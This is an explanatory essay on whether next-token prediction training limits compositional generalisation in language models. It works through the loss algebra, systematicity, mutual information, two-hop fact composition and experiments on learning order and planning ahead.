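# Does next-token prediction training limit compositional generalisation in large language models?

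## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Their developers repeatedly adjust a neural network to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, comes before any training in following instructions and provides most of a model's knowledge of language and the world.

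Compositional generalisation is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts learned in other combinations. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image model that has seen cows and beaches separately and should be able to handle a cow on a beach. The same applies to words in a sentence and facts in a chain of reasoning.

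Some researchers suspect that next-token prediction is a poor way to teach compositional generalisation. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, point out that the training score counts an error when a model predicts "mom" and the text has "mother", although the meaning is the same. They think this biases models toward surface form. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) attributes many weaknesses, from error accumulation to misaligned supervision, to the same training objective. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas make a narrower, more technical claim in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, that training makes tokens that belong together share less information inside the model.

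### Tokens, layers and the next-token loss

A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

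The loss at each position in the training text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text goes on with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The next-token loss is the average of these values over the training text, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps to lower it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives roughly 2.5 nats per token as typical of natural language, which is the loss from giving every actual token a probability of about 8%.

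The training loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token. It has no term for meaning, grammar or truth, but many kinds of knowledge improve prediction. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, learning to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by ___" can teach a model that these are flowers, and "The square root of 4 is ___" can teach it some arithmetic. "The professor said that ___" may teach it to expect "he". This is a surface correlation, a pattern of tokens occurring together that helps predict text without capturing the structure or meaning behind it. The next-token objective rewards both real structure and spurious regularities when they improve prediction. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of causal judgment, criticises it for rewarding the spurious ones, but that does little to settle whether it limits compositional generalisation.

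Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. Every layer then updates the vector at each position. The attention step brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and the feed-forward step transforms each position's vector on its own. A token representation is the vector at one position after a given layer. After the last layer, the model turns the representation at each position into probabilities for the next token. A representation must therefore help predict the next token and also supply the information that later positions need from this one.

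Semantic integration is the process by which a model combines its representations of a phrase's parts into one usable representation of the phrase's meaning. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines a small case of this, in words that the model Llama2-7B reads as two tokens. The researchers copied parts of the model's internal activity at the second token from a run on one word into a run on another. Before Layer 1 the copying had no effect, because the second position held nothing but its own token. Copying the output of Layer 1's attention step closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, the largest effect of any single component. Aljaafari and colleagues look for integration in whole phrases by merging the vectors of a phrase's tokens into one and measuring how much accuracy the model loses, a method called constituent pooling.

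### Compositionality and systematicity

The principle of compositionality, in its standard form, is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what it means. A constituent is a word or phrase that acts as a unit in a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses the example "Book thieves steal", which joins the constituents "book thieves" and "steal". Anyone who knows the meanings of both constituents and the rule for joining a noun phrase to a verb can understand the sentence, even when reading it for the first time.

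In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used a related fact to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", in the wording of *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025). They called this property systematicity. Memorising a phrase book would not produce it. A tourist could learn from one how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps of that kind.

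If a sentence has parts in a structure (noun phrase, verb, noun phrase) and each word contributes about the same meaning wherever it appears, then someone who can understand one of the two sentences can also understand the other. If sentences had no meaningful parts, understanding one would no more imply understanding the other than knowing the word "rabbit" implies knowing the word "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument about thoughts and concluded that mental representations must have parts too.

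Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the networks of the day gave no reason to expect this. A network with one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "the girl as the one loved" can represent the thought that John loves the girl. But nothing connects those units to "John as the one loved", so nothing guarantees that the network can represent that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn did allow that a network might implement a system of structured symbols.

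Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about explaining systematicity, not predicting test scores. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store the four as a list and get every one right. Its behaviour would be perfectly systematic, but the list would not explain why minds that speak this language always have all four sentences and never only three.

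High scores alone don't show that a language model composes, because it could have memorised the answers. Useful tests therefore use held-out combinations, which researchers exclude from training while still training the model on their parts. Even then, a right answer is evidence about behaviour, and finding out how the model reached it requires examining its representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that language models handle new sentences without composing. If they do, the human ability to handle new sentences would be weaker evidence for compositionality than philosophers have supposed.

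Natural language is also only partly systematic. Someone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" may well not understand "within a watch", and the idiomatic meaning of "he kicked the bucket" doesn't follow from its words. Elmoznino and colleagues add that the principle of compositionality, read literally, allows any function from parts to wholes, however arbitrary, so they propose that the function should also be simple. A fair test therefore needs combinations whose meaning follows from the parts by some rule.

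### Entropy and mutual information

The claim about tokens sharing less information uses terms with exact definitions. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits or nats. For a variable Y whose values y have probabilities p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Mutual information is the difference, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

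I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Take two fair bits, X and Y, that agree 90% of the time. Each on its own is a coin flip, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Now suppose that X turns out to be 1. Y is then 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The sum is the same if X is 0, so the conditional entropy is 0.469 bits and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The mutual information would be 1 bit if the bits always agreed and 0 if they were independent. The measure is symmetric, so Y gives as much information about X as X gives about Y. Engineers call this set-up a noisy channel. LibreTexts' *Example- Symmetric Binary Channel* uses the same arithmetic, subtracting the loss from the information sent to get the information that gets through.

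If X were the text so far and Y the next token, a model that gave probability 0.9 to the matching value would have an average next-token loss of 0.469 bits.

People often cite the data-processing inequality when arguing about information inside a network. Under this inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does.

X and Y can be two tokens in a text, in which case their mutual information is a property of the language. They can also be a model's vectors for those tokens at some layer, and their mutual information is then a property of the model.

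### A question with two hops

Answering the question "Where was a's mother born?", where a is a person, requires combining two facts, that a's mother is b and that b was born in c. This is a two-hop question, and the unstated middle item, the mother b, is called the bridge. A person might write down the bridge before answering. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a harder version in which the model has to give c immediately, so any use of the bridge must happen inside the network.

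Two-hop questions, such as where a person's mother was born, are convenient to study because their parts are easy to separate. A researcher can invent a world of people and places, train a model on every fact in it, and include only some of the two-hop sentences. Zhang and Chen distinguish two ways a model may fit such a training set. It may recall the bridge, here the mother, and then recall her birthplace, which works for everyone in that world. Or it may rely on something specific to the two-hop sentences it saw, such as stored answers. Both methods do well on the training sentences, but only the first works for a mother who never served as a bridge in training.

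The next-token loss also trains the model to predict words other than the answer. In the sentence "a's mother's birthplace is c", the model has to predict "birthplace" as well as c, but the context doesn't determine that word, since the text after "a's mother's" could equally have continued with "employer" or "husband". Many laboratory studies of two-hop questions avoid this by using an answer-only loss, which scores only the prediction of c.

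### Three claims that are often run together

Suppose a model knows both facts but still gets the birthplace wrong. People who blame next-token training for this error may be making any of three claims, and the wrong answer is equally consistent with all three.

The objective claim is that the best solution to the next-token loss does not compose. If it is true, even a model with the lowest possible loss would rely on surface correlations and fail on new combinations. In their strongest form, the complaints in *Beyond Tokens* and *CausalFlip* amount to this claim. The relevant evidence is a mathematical analysis of which predictor has the lowest loss and whether that predictor composes. Failures of actual models count for little, since none has reached the minimum. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a result against the claim. It studies how well a model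 trained to predict one token ahead can produce the next k tokens, and shows that if some test can tell the continuations from real ones, the model's next-token loss can still be reduced. A low enough loss would therefore force a model to capture structure well beyond the next token.

According to the training claim, the loss has a solution that composes, but training on a finite amount of text either doesn't reach it or reaches it and then loses it. Only experiments can test this. The cleanest ones keep the architecture fixed, change the loss or the data, and track accuracy on held-out combinations throughout training. Zhang and Chen did this with a transformer of their own design. Under the answer-only loss, it learned to answer almost all the held-out two-hop questions and kept the ability. Under the next-token loss, its accuracy on them rose and later declined.

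The architecture claim is that the network's design limits compositional generalisation, whatever the loss. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument belongs here because it concerned what a network represents by default, not its training target. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) restates their case. The architecture claim can be tested by training different architectures with the same loss, then repeating the comparison with another loss. Three of the networks in Zhang and Chen's study, including an ordinary eight-layer transformer, never scored above 1.2% on the held-out questions under either loss. This is evidence for the claim, but the models had only a few million weights and were trained on an invented world of a thousand entities, so they were very different from commercial systems.

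The objective claim and the training claim cannot both be true of the same text, because the training claim assumes a composing solution that the objective claim denies. The architecture claim is compatible with either. The three claims also call for different fixes. If the objective is at fault, developers need another training target, and more text of the same kind won't help. If training is at fault, different data or a different stopping point might be enough. If the architecture is at fault, a new loss would not fix the problem.

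## Working out what the next-token loss rewards

The next-token loss gives every token the same weight, whether a model can predict it from the previous word or only by combining several facts. The strongest argument that the loss favours surface statistics is based on this equal weighting. Most tokens are fairly easy to guess from the few before them, so a network can remove most of its loss by learning which tokens tend to follow which. Combining parts matters for far fewer tokens, and even then a surface correlation often narrows down the answer. Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, so on this argument a network will learn surface correlations first and then have little to gain from learning to combine parts. It will therefore rely on those correlations when it meets a new combination.

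A few lines of algebra can test the part of this argument about the best possible predictor. Testing the rest, which is about what training does on the way to that predictor, requires experiments.

### The loss of the best possible predictor

Let c be a context, meaning all the text before some position. The text continues with token x with probability p(x|c), and the model gives x the probability q(x|c). The model's expected loss in that context is

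−Σ p(x|c) ln q(x|c),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x|c) ln p(x|c) splits this into two terms:

−Σ p(x|c) ln p(x|c) + Σ p(x|c) ln [p(x|c) / q(x|c)].

The first term is the entropy of the next token in that context. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the text's and positive otherwise. Averaged over all contexts, this gives

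expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text.

The entropy does not depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence. The ideal predictor matches the text's next-token probabilities in every context that occurs.

Iyer and colleagues complain that a model loses points for "mom" when the text has "mother". Suppose each word appears half the time in some context. A model that gives both words a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, all of it entropy. A model that gives "mom" 0.9 and "mother" 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 is divergence. The loss on any single token does depend on the exact word, but the average loss is lowest when the model gives the two words equal probability.

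In text that always gives the right place, only one token can follow "is" in the two-hop sentence "a's mother's birthplace is c", so the entropy there is zero. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten places has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, all of it divergence. To reach the minimum, a model must give the right place a probability of 1 in every such sentence in the text. The ideal predictor therefore gets combinations right wherever the text requires it, which contradicts the objective claim that the best solution to the loss does not compose.

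The algebra covers only the model's outputs, so a table that stored the right probabilities for every context would have the same minimal loss as a network that recalled the mother and then her birthplace. Where the text gives the wrong birthplace 5% of the time, the ideal predictor also gives the wrong birthplace 5% of the time.

### Contexts that never occur in training

The loss averages over contexts, weighting each one by how often it occurs. A context that never occurs has a weight of zero, so the model's prediction there doesn't affect the loss. Real training uses a finite set of documents, which leaves out nearly every possible context. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 127 trillion different three-token sequences.

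The lowest possible loss on a finite training set also differs from the lowest possible loss on the language it came from. If a context occurs only once in the training set, it has only one continuation there, so the entropy of the next token is zero. Full contexts, counted from the start of a document, almost never repeat, so the lowest possible training loss is close to zero. A model could reach it by storing the documents word for word, but that model would be useless on new text.

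Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, prove an upper limit on the gap between a model's loss on its training set and its expected loss on new text from the same source. The limit rises with the mutual information between the training set and the learned weights, which measures roughly how much the weights depend on that particular sample. It also rises with context length and falls as the amount of text grows. In their experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, longer contexts lowered the loss on both training and new text, but more so on the training text.

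That result is reassuring about new text from the same source, but not about held-out combinations. If researchers remove every sentence that uses a certain mother as a bridge, those sentences have probability zero in the source too, so a model can get all of them wrong without affecting its expected loss.

The model's behaviour there depends on the data, the architecture and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). None of these reliably favours the structured answer. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which a hierarchical grammar and a non-hierarchical one explained the training data equally well. Neither transformers nor recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical one.

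### How much composition is worth

Even when the training text contains sentences that require composition, the reward for learning it may be small. Suppose that one token in 1,000 needs composition, and that a model without it guesses among ten equally likely candidates. The model's loss on each of those tokens is 2.30 nats, so learning to compose would lower the mean loss by 2.30 / 1,000, or 0.0023 nats per token. That is about 0.1% of a typical loss of 2.5 nats.

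By comparison, a word-pair regularity (such as "of" making "the" more likely) that reduces the loss by 0.5 nats on one token in ten lowers the mean loss by 0.05 nats, about 22 times as much.

Surface correlations can shrink the reward further. If the person's surname narrows the ten candidates to two, the model's loss on the answer falls to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, without any composition. Recalling the mother and her birthplace would then lower the loss by only 0.0007 nats per token.

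These figures support the critics' claim about what models learn first, but they are weaker evidence about what models have learned by the end of training. Once a model has learned a word-pair regularity, it can only reduce the loss further by learning something else. The reward of 0.0023 nats is also small only because it is averaged over all tokens, and one token in 1,000 is still a billion examples in a training set of a trillion tokens.

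The share of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one mechanism for combining parts helped with one token in 50, at the same saving of 2.30 nats, it would lower the average loss by 0.046 nats, nearly as much as the word pair. Ordinary grammar might come close to that, since almost every sentence combines familiar words in a new way. Chaining two facts about people is probably much rarer. So the incentive to learn composition probably varies a lot between kinds of combination.

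### What models learn first

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) measured the order in which Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, learned the statistics of its training data. EleutherAI published copies of each model from many points in training, so anyone can test what a model had learned by a given step. The researchers generated nonsense text that kept only the simplest statistics of the training data. In unigram text, each token appears at random according to its overall frequency. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that has learned only these statistics predicts the text as well as possible, while a model that relies on grammar and meaning does worse.

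The loss on both kinds of nonsense fell steeply at the start of training and reached its low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigram text and then for bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, as the models learned patterns beyond single tokens and pairs. After that it fell again, which Belrose and colleagues think is because the models had learned to identify the kind of nonsense from the passage itself. In the largest model, with 12 billion weights, that ability appeared for bigram text after step 8,000. Retraining with different random seeds barely changed the curves.

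Later work is consistent with this order. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should study training as well as finished models, and cites a finding by Chang and Bergen that a small part of the network specialises in word pairs early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that models of different designs and sizes go through similar phases.

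It is less clear why models learn simple statistics first. Networks may have a built-in bias toward simple patterns. *Position* suggests that they may instead learn whatever occurs most often, and that the most frequent patterns in real data are possibly just simple ones. If the second explanation is right, adding more text that requires composition should make models learn to compose sooner. Studies of factual knowledge give this some support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that models learn facts only after a long plateau, which is affected by how often people and things appear in the data. The best test would be to change the training data deliberately, but the review notes that researchers seldom do this at a realistic scale because of the cost.

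Early reliance on simple statistics also seems to weaken as models grow. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares models with people on cloze tests, in which people fill in the next word of a sentence. Larger models matched people's answers better and were less sensitive to which words tend to occur together, but even the best models gave people's answers too little probability.

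### Text built from a hierarchy of rules

Experiments on ordinary text can show which statistics a model has learned, but nobody knows the full set of rules behind the text. Cagnetta and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the rules themselves. Their generator starts with one hidden symbol and replaces it with a short group of symbols one level down, then does the same to each of those until it reaches the tokens. Each hidden symbol has several possible replacements, which the researchers choose at random once and then keep fixed. No two symbols share a replacement, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the hidden symbols. The model has to predict the last token from all the others.

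The main next-token experiment used four levels with 32 symbols each, and each symbol could be replaced by any of 8 pairs of symbols. Every sequence therefore had 16 tokens and 15 hidden symbols, and the rules allowed about 10¹⁵ different sequences. Training could cover only a tiny fraction of them, so a model could not do well on new sequences by memorising old ones.

A network can find the hidden symbols through correlations between tokens. Pairs of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol have the same statistical relation to the last token. Chance variation hides this in a small training set, but with enough data the network can detect that the pairs behave alike and treat them as equivalent. The 256 pairs that can occur at the lowest level then reduce to 32 symbols, and the network can repeat the process one level up.

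The theory predicts that the model learns in steps. After the first step it makes full use of the last two tokens, after the second the last four, then eight, then sixteen. Each step needs far more data than the one before. With the settings above and all rules equally common, Cagnetta and colleagues' formula gives about 22,000 training sequences for the second level, 1.4 million for the third and 89 million for the fourth, a factor of 64 each time.

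Each step also cuts the removable part of the loss to roughly a quarter. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, this part falls as the inverse cube root of the amount of data, so eight times as many sequences halve it. The transformers in the experiment followed the predicted curve. When the researchers made some rules much rarer than others, the rare ones needed proportionally more data, and knowing the common rules did not help the model deduce them.

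In this setting, the network discovers structure through correlations between tokens, so learning surface statistics is not opposed to learning structure. The next-token loss is enough to teach rules that combine parts, and the obstacle is the amount of data that deeper or rarer rules require. This fits the training claim that a compositional solution exists but finite training may not reach it.

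The theory makes strong assumptions, including that a model learns a rule as soon as the data are sufficient to reveal the rule's effect. It also leaves out limits on network size and training time. Every sequence has a tree of the same shape, whereas the trees of real sentences vary. A hidden symbol's replacements do not depend on its context, but a word's meaning often does. The test sequences come from the same generator as the training sequences, and no rule or pairing was deliberately held out, so a low loss here is weaker evidence of compositional generalisation than a high score on held-out combinations would be.

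### Signs of frequency in finished models

If training leaves a model partly reliant on what is common in text, the effect should show in tasks where frequency is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). Autoregression means predicting each item of a sequence from the earlier ones. In the first version of the work, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they used the training objective to predict where models would fail. One prediction was that a model would be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks with exactly one right answer.

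The argument uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to the probability of the question given that answer, multiplied by how likely the answer is as a piece of text. When deciphering a coded message, a perfect model would give every wrong answer a probability of zero, so how likely each answer is as text would not matter. With an imperfect model, it can. Suppose the model gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 under the right answer and 0.1 under a wrong one, but the wrong answer is 20 times as likely as text. The right answer then scores 0.9 and the wrong one scores 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the model picks the wrong one.

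McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that rarely appear in text, such as decoding simple ciphers, so that models would make enough errors to study. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for one cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. The rule was the same in both cases, so a model that simply applied it to each letter would have scored about the same on both. This is evidence that GPT-4 did not apply the rule to new content independently of what that content was.

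The same research group then tested OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tests but was still more accurate on more probable material. The researchers point out that o1's training probably still included next-word prediction.

This appears to be the latest replication, but GPT-4 and o1 are both several generations old, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question. The result also doesn't establish that the objective is the cause. A model trained another way on the same text would also see likely sentences more often than unlikely ones, and even a good decoder should prefer likely sentences when it is unsure of a few letters. The tests do show that the two models fell some way short of the ideal predictor on rare material, where the theory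 of hierarchical text predicts that a shortage of data matters most.

### How later tokens train earlier positions

The main reply to the critics is that the next-token loss also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens. Attention lets later positions read vectors from earlier ones, so a poor prediction at position 50 leads training to adjust the computation both there and at the earlier positions that fed into it. A vector can therefore come to hold information that does not help predict the next token but helps predict much later ones.

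Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to measure how much this matters in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They distinguish two reasons why a vector might be useful later. With pre-caching, the model computes something specifically because it will be useful at later positions. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something to predict the next token, and it happens to be useful later too. To tell the two apart, they trained some models "myopically", blocking the training signal from each prediction to the vectors at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read those earlier vectors, but training never adjusts them to help later predictions.

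They first built a task that calls for preparation. At each position the model receives a random number. At some positions it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sines and add them up. Computing each sine when its number arrives doesn't help with the current answer, but it makes the later sums easy. Normally trained models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often sums came up. Myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26.

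On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 design on 4.6 million short passages. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a version that could not see earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which suggests that breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit. In the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size from the 70-million model upwards. But those models had already been trained normally before the experiment, so this result is less direct than the GPT-2 one.

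Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger effect. Their small models, trained on TinyStories, had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap of 0.76 nats is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found. The two studies used different texts and models, and Rofin and colleagues also used stricter blocking. Wu and colleagues still let later predictions train the weights that prepare an earlier vector for attention to read, but Rofin and colleagues did not. This difference may explain some of the extra loss.

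One of their toy tasks is closer to composition. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. A two-layer transformer can solve it if its first layer marks every position right after an "A" and its second layer uses the marks. The marks don't help predict the next token during the first half, because those tokens are random. Normal models could learn the task, but myopic models could not.

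The bridge in a two-hop question can be a similar case. In "a's mother's birthplace is c", recalling the mother when the model reads "mother's" does little to help predict "birthplace" but helps predict c later. Under normal training, the loss on c can therefore teach the network to recall her early, but Zhang and Chen's results suggest that the losses on the words in between can interfere with this.

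Training does still favour whatever is immediately useful. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then tried to read the state of the board from its vectors. They could recover the state of squares that affected the next legal move more accurately than that of the other squares, though both better than chance. The training signal from the immediate prediction strengthened only the representations of the relevant squares. The representations of the other squares were strengthened by later predictions and by the transformer's use of the same weights at every position, which lets a skill learned for one position carry over to others.

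A model can also carry information about later tokens without planning for them. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues found that vector features that served the next token contributed more to predicting tokens several places ahead than features that mattered mainly for later predictions. This is again what the breadcrumbs explanation predicts.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, approached the question with mutual information. They trained small transformers with the next-token loss on artificial grammars and on finding paths through graphs. A separate network compressed all of a model's vectors for the prompt into one code from a limited set, and did the same for the final vector behind each later output token. They then estimated how much information the prompt's code shared with each later code.

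For the grammar, the shared information was highest for the first output token and fell to about a fifth of that by the tenth. For the graphs, it stayed high for later steps of the path, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. The same objective thus led to short-range computation on the grammar and longer-range computation on the graphs.

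Shared information could arise without planning, because the prompt lists all the connections in the graph and a summary of the prompt might reflect them. To address this, a second test used graphs with two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the model gave one correct path, its code for the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. So the model had partly separated correct paths from the decoy before it wrote any output.

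The model answered 92% of questions correctly on short paths and 60% on long ones. Training it to predict several tokens at once raised its accuracy on long paths to 85% but did not improve it on short ones. Next-token training fails more badly on some other path-finding tasks. The next-token loss can therefore teach a network to prepare for later steps, but in these experiments the model's accuracy fell as the number of steps grew.

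## Checking the claim that training makes linked tokens share less information

Some tokenizers split "mammal" into three tokens, "m", "amm" and "al". Aljaafari and colleagues start from the intuition that these tokens are so strongly dependent that averaging their vectors into one should do a model little harm. In their constituent pooling experiments, models often lost a lot of accuracy, especially when the vectors were merged in early layers. They attribute this to next-token training, which they say makes token representations within a layer share less information and so delays semantic integration until later layers.

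Mutual information has an exact definition, so readers can check each step of the reasoning. If the steps hold, the next-token loss itself makes it harder for models to combine the parts of a phrase.

### How the argument runs

Write R_l(X) for the token representations at all positions after layer l, R_l(X_i) for the representation at position i alone, and Y for the next token. The information that layer l carries about the next token is

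I(Y; R_l(X)) = H(Y) − H(Y | R_l(X)).

Training lowers the uncertainty about Y that remains given the last layer. Since the entropy H(Y) depends only on the text, Aljaafari and colleagues treat this drop as an increase in the last layer's information about Y.

Merging R_l(X_i) and R_l(X_j) removes little information about Y if they share a lot of information, because one mostly repeats the other, but it removes more if they share little. Aljaafari and colleagues argue that they share little, because of the training objective and the way tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) choose their tokens. On their account, attention therefore has to connect the parts of a phrase gradually, over many layers, and merging does the most damage early on, before attention has connected them.

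### Two versions with opposite inequalities

The argument has changed between versions. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs*, treated training as maximising the sum of every layer's information about Y. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a model could leave the combining of tokens to later layers. To show that waiting pays, they gave an inequality for any three layers p < q < r:

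I(R_p(X); R_q(X)) < I(R_p(X); R_r(X)).

If this were true, a distant layer would hold more information about an early layer than a nearby layer does. They concluded that the training objective "implies minimising the mutual information" between the representations of two tokens in the same layer.

The version published in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics, has the inequality the other way round:

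I(R_p(X); R_r(X)) ≤ I(R_p(X); R_q(X)).

This is the correct inequality, known as the data-processing inequality. Suppose layer p carries 10 bits about the text and layer q keeps 8 of them. Layer r computes its vectors only from those of layer q, so it can hold at most those 8 bits. The earlier inequality would require it to hold more than 8, which is impossible.

Information about the input cannot grow with depth, so a model gains none by waiting until later layers to combine tokens. The correction matters because the old inequality implied that this information did grow, which was the reason for waiting.

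The corrected inequality supports the weaker point that it is useful to keep the details of each token for as long as the model might need them, because no later layer can recover what an early layer discards. But combining tokens doesn't require discarding anything. Attention can add information about "m" and "amm" to the vector at "al" while the vectors at "m" and "amm" stay in place. A transformer could integrate a word in its first few layers and still keep every token. Pooling forces a choice between combining tokens and keeping their details because it replaces three vectors with one, which an ordinary transformer never does.

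Aljaafari and colleagues also dropped the sum over layers, and now write that training does not directly optimise earlier layers for information about the next token. They removed the claim that the objective minimises mutual information from the theoretical section, which now relies mostly on tokenisation. In discussing their results, they still attribute the low sharing of information to the training objective, but they no longer derive this.

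### Whole layers and pairs of positions

Even the correct inequality does not constrain how much information linked tokens share. R_p(X) stands for all of a layer's vectors together, while the claim is about two vectors within the same layer. The information two positions share can rise while the information in the whole layer stays the same.

In a text of two tokens, let each token be an independent coin flip. Before any attention, the vector at position 1 holds the first flip and the vector at position 2 holds the second. The two vectors share 0 bits of information, and the layer as a whole holds 2 bits. If attention copies the first flip into position 2, that vector holds both flips. The two vectors then share 1 bit, and the layer still holds 2. The data-processing inequality allows this increase in shared information, and it would also allow a decrease.

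Attention is meant for this kind of copying. Results on two-token words in Llama2-7B suggest that linked tokens share more information as early as Layer 1.

Copying information from earlier tokens greatly lowers the next-token loss. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a model that could not see earlier tokens had a far higher loss than a normal one.

Training plausibly also puts some pressure on linked tokens to share less information. A vector has limited room, and attention can fetch a fact from any earlier position, so storing the same fact at several positions is wasteful. But this argument gives no reason to expect that pressure to outweigh the pressure to share more, and only measurement can settle how the two balance.

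### Parts that share nothing can still compose

Even if training did reduce the information that linked tokens share, it wouldn't follow that composition suffers. The exclusive-or function shows why. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let C be 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The table lists the four equally likely cases, with two ways of merging A and B into one number.

| A | B | C | A + B | Larger of A and B |
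|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A and B are independent, so I(A;B) is 0. Learning only A leaves C equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(A;C) is 0, and I(B;C) is 0 for the same reason. But someone who learns both A and B knows C for certain, so together they carry 1 bit of information about C, all of which comes from how they combine.

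Combining the bits this way lowers the next-token loss. In a training text made of such triples, written A, B, C, no model can predict A or B, so the loss on each is 0.69 nats. A model that ignores the rule has the same loss on C, so its average is also 0.69. A model that combines the bits has zero loss on C, which brings its average down to 0.46.

The more information two parts share, the less there is to combine. Two bits A and B together carry H(A) + H(B) − I(A;B), which is 2 bits if they are independent and 1 if they are copies of each other. If B always equalled A, C would always be 0. Language is usually less extreme, but an adjective and a noun are typically useful together because each adds information the other lacks. "Blue" gives little indication that a thing is square, so describing a blue square takes both words.

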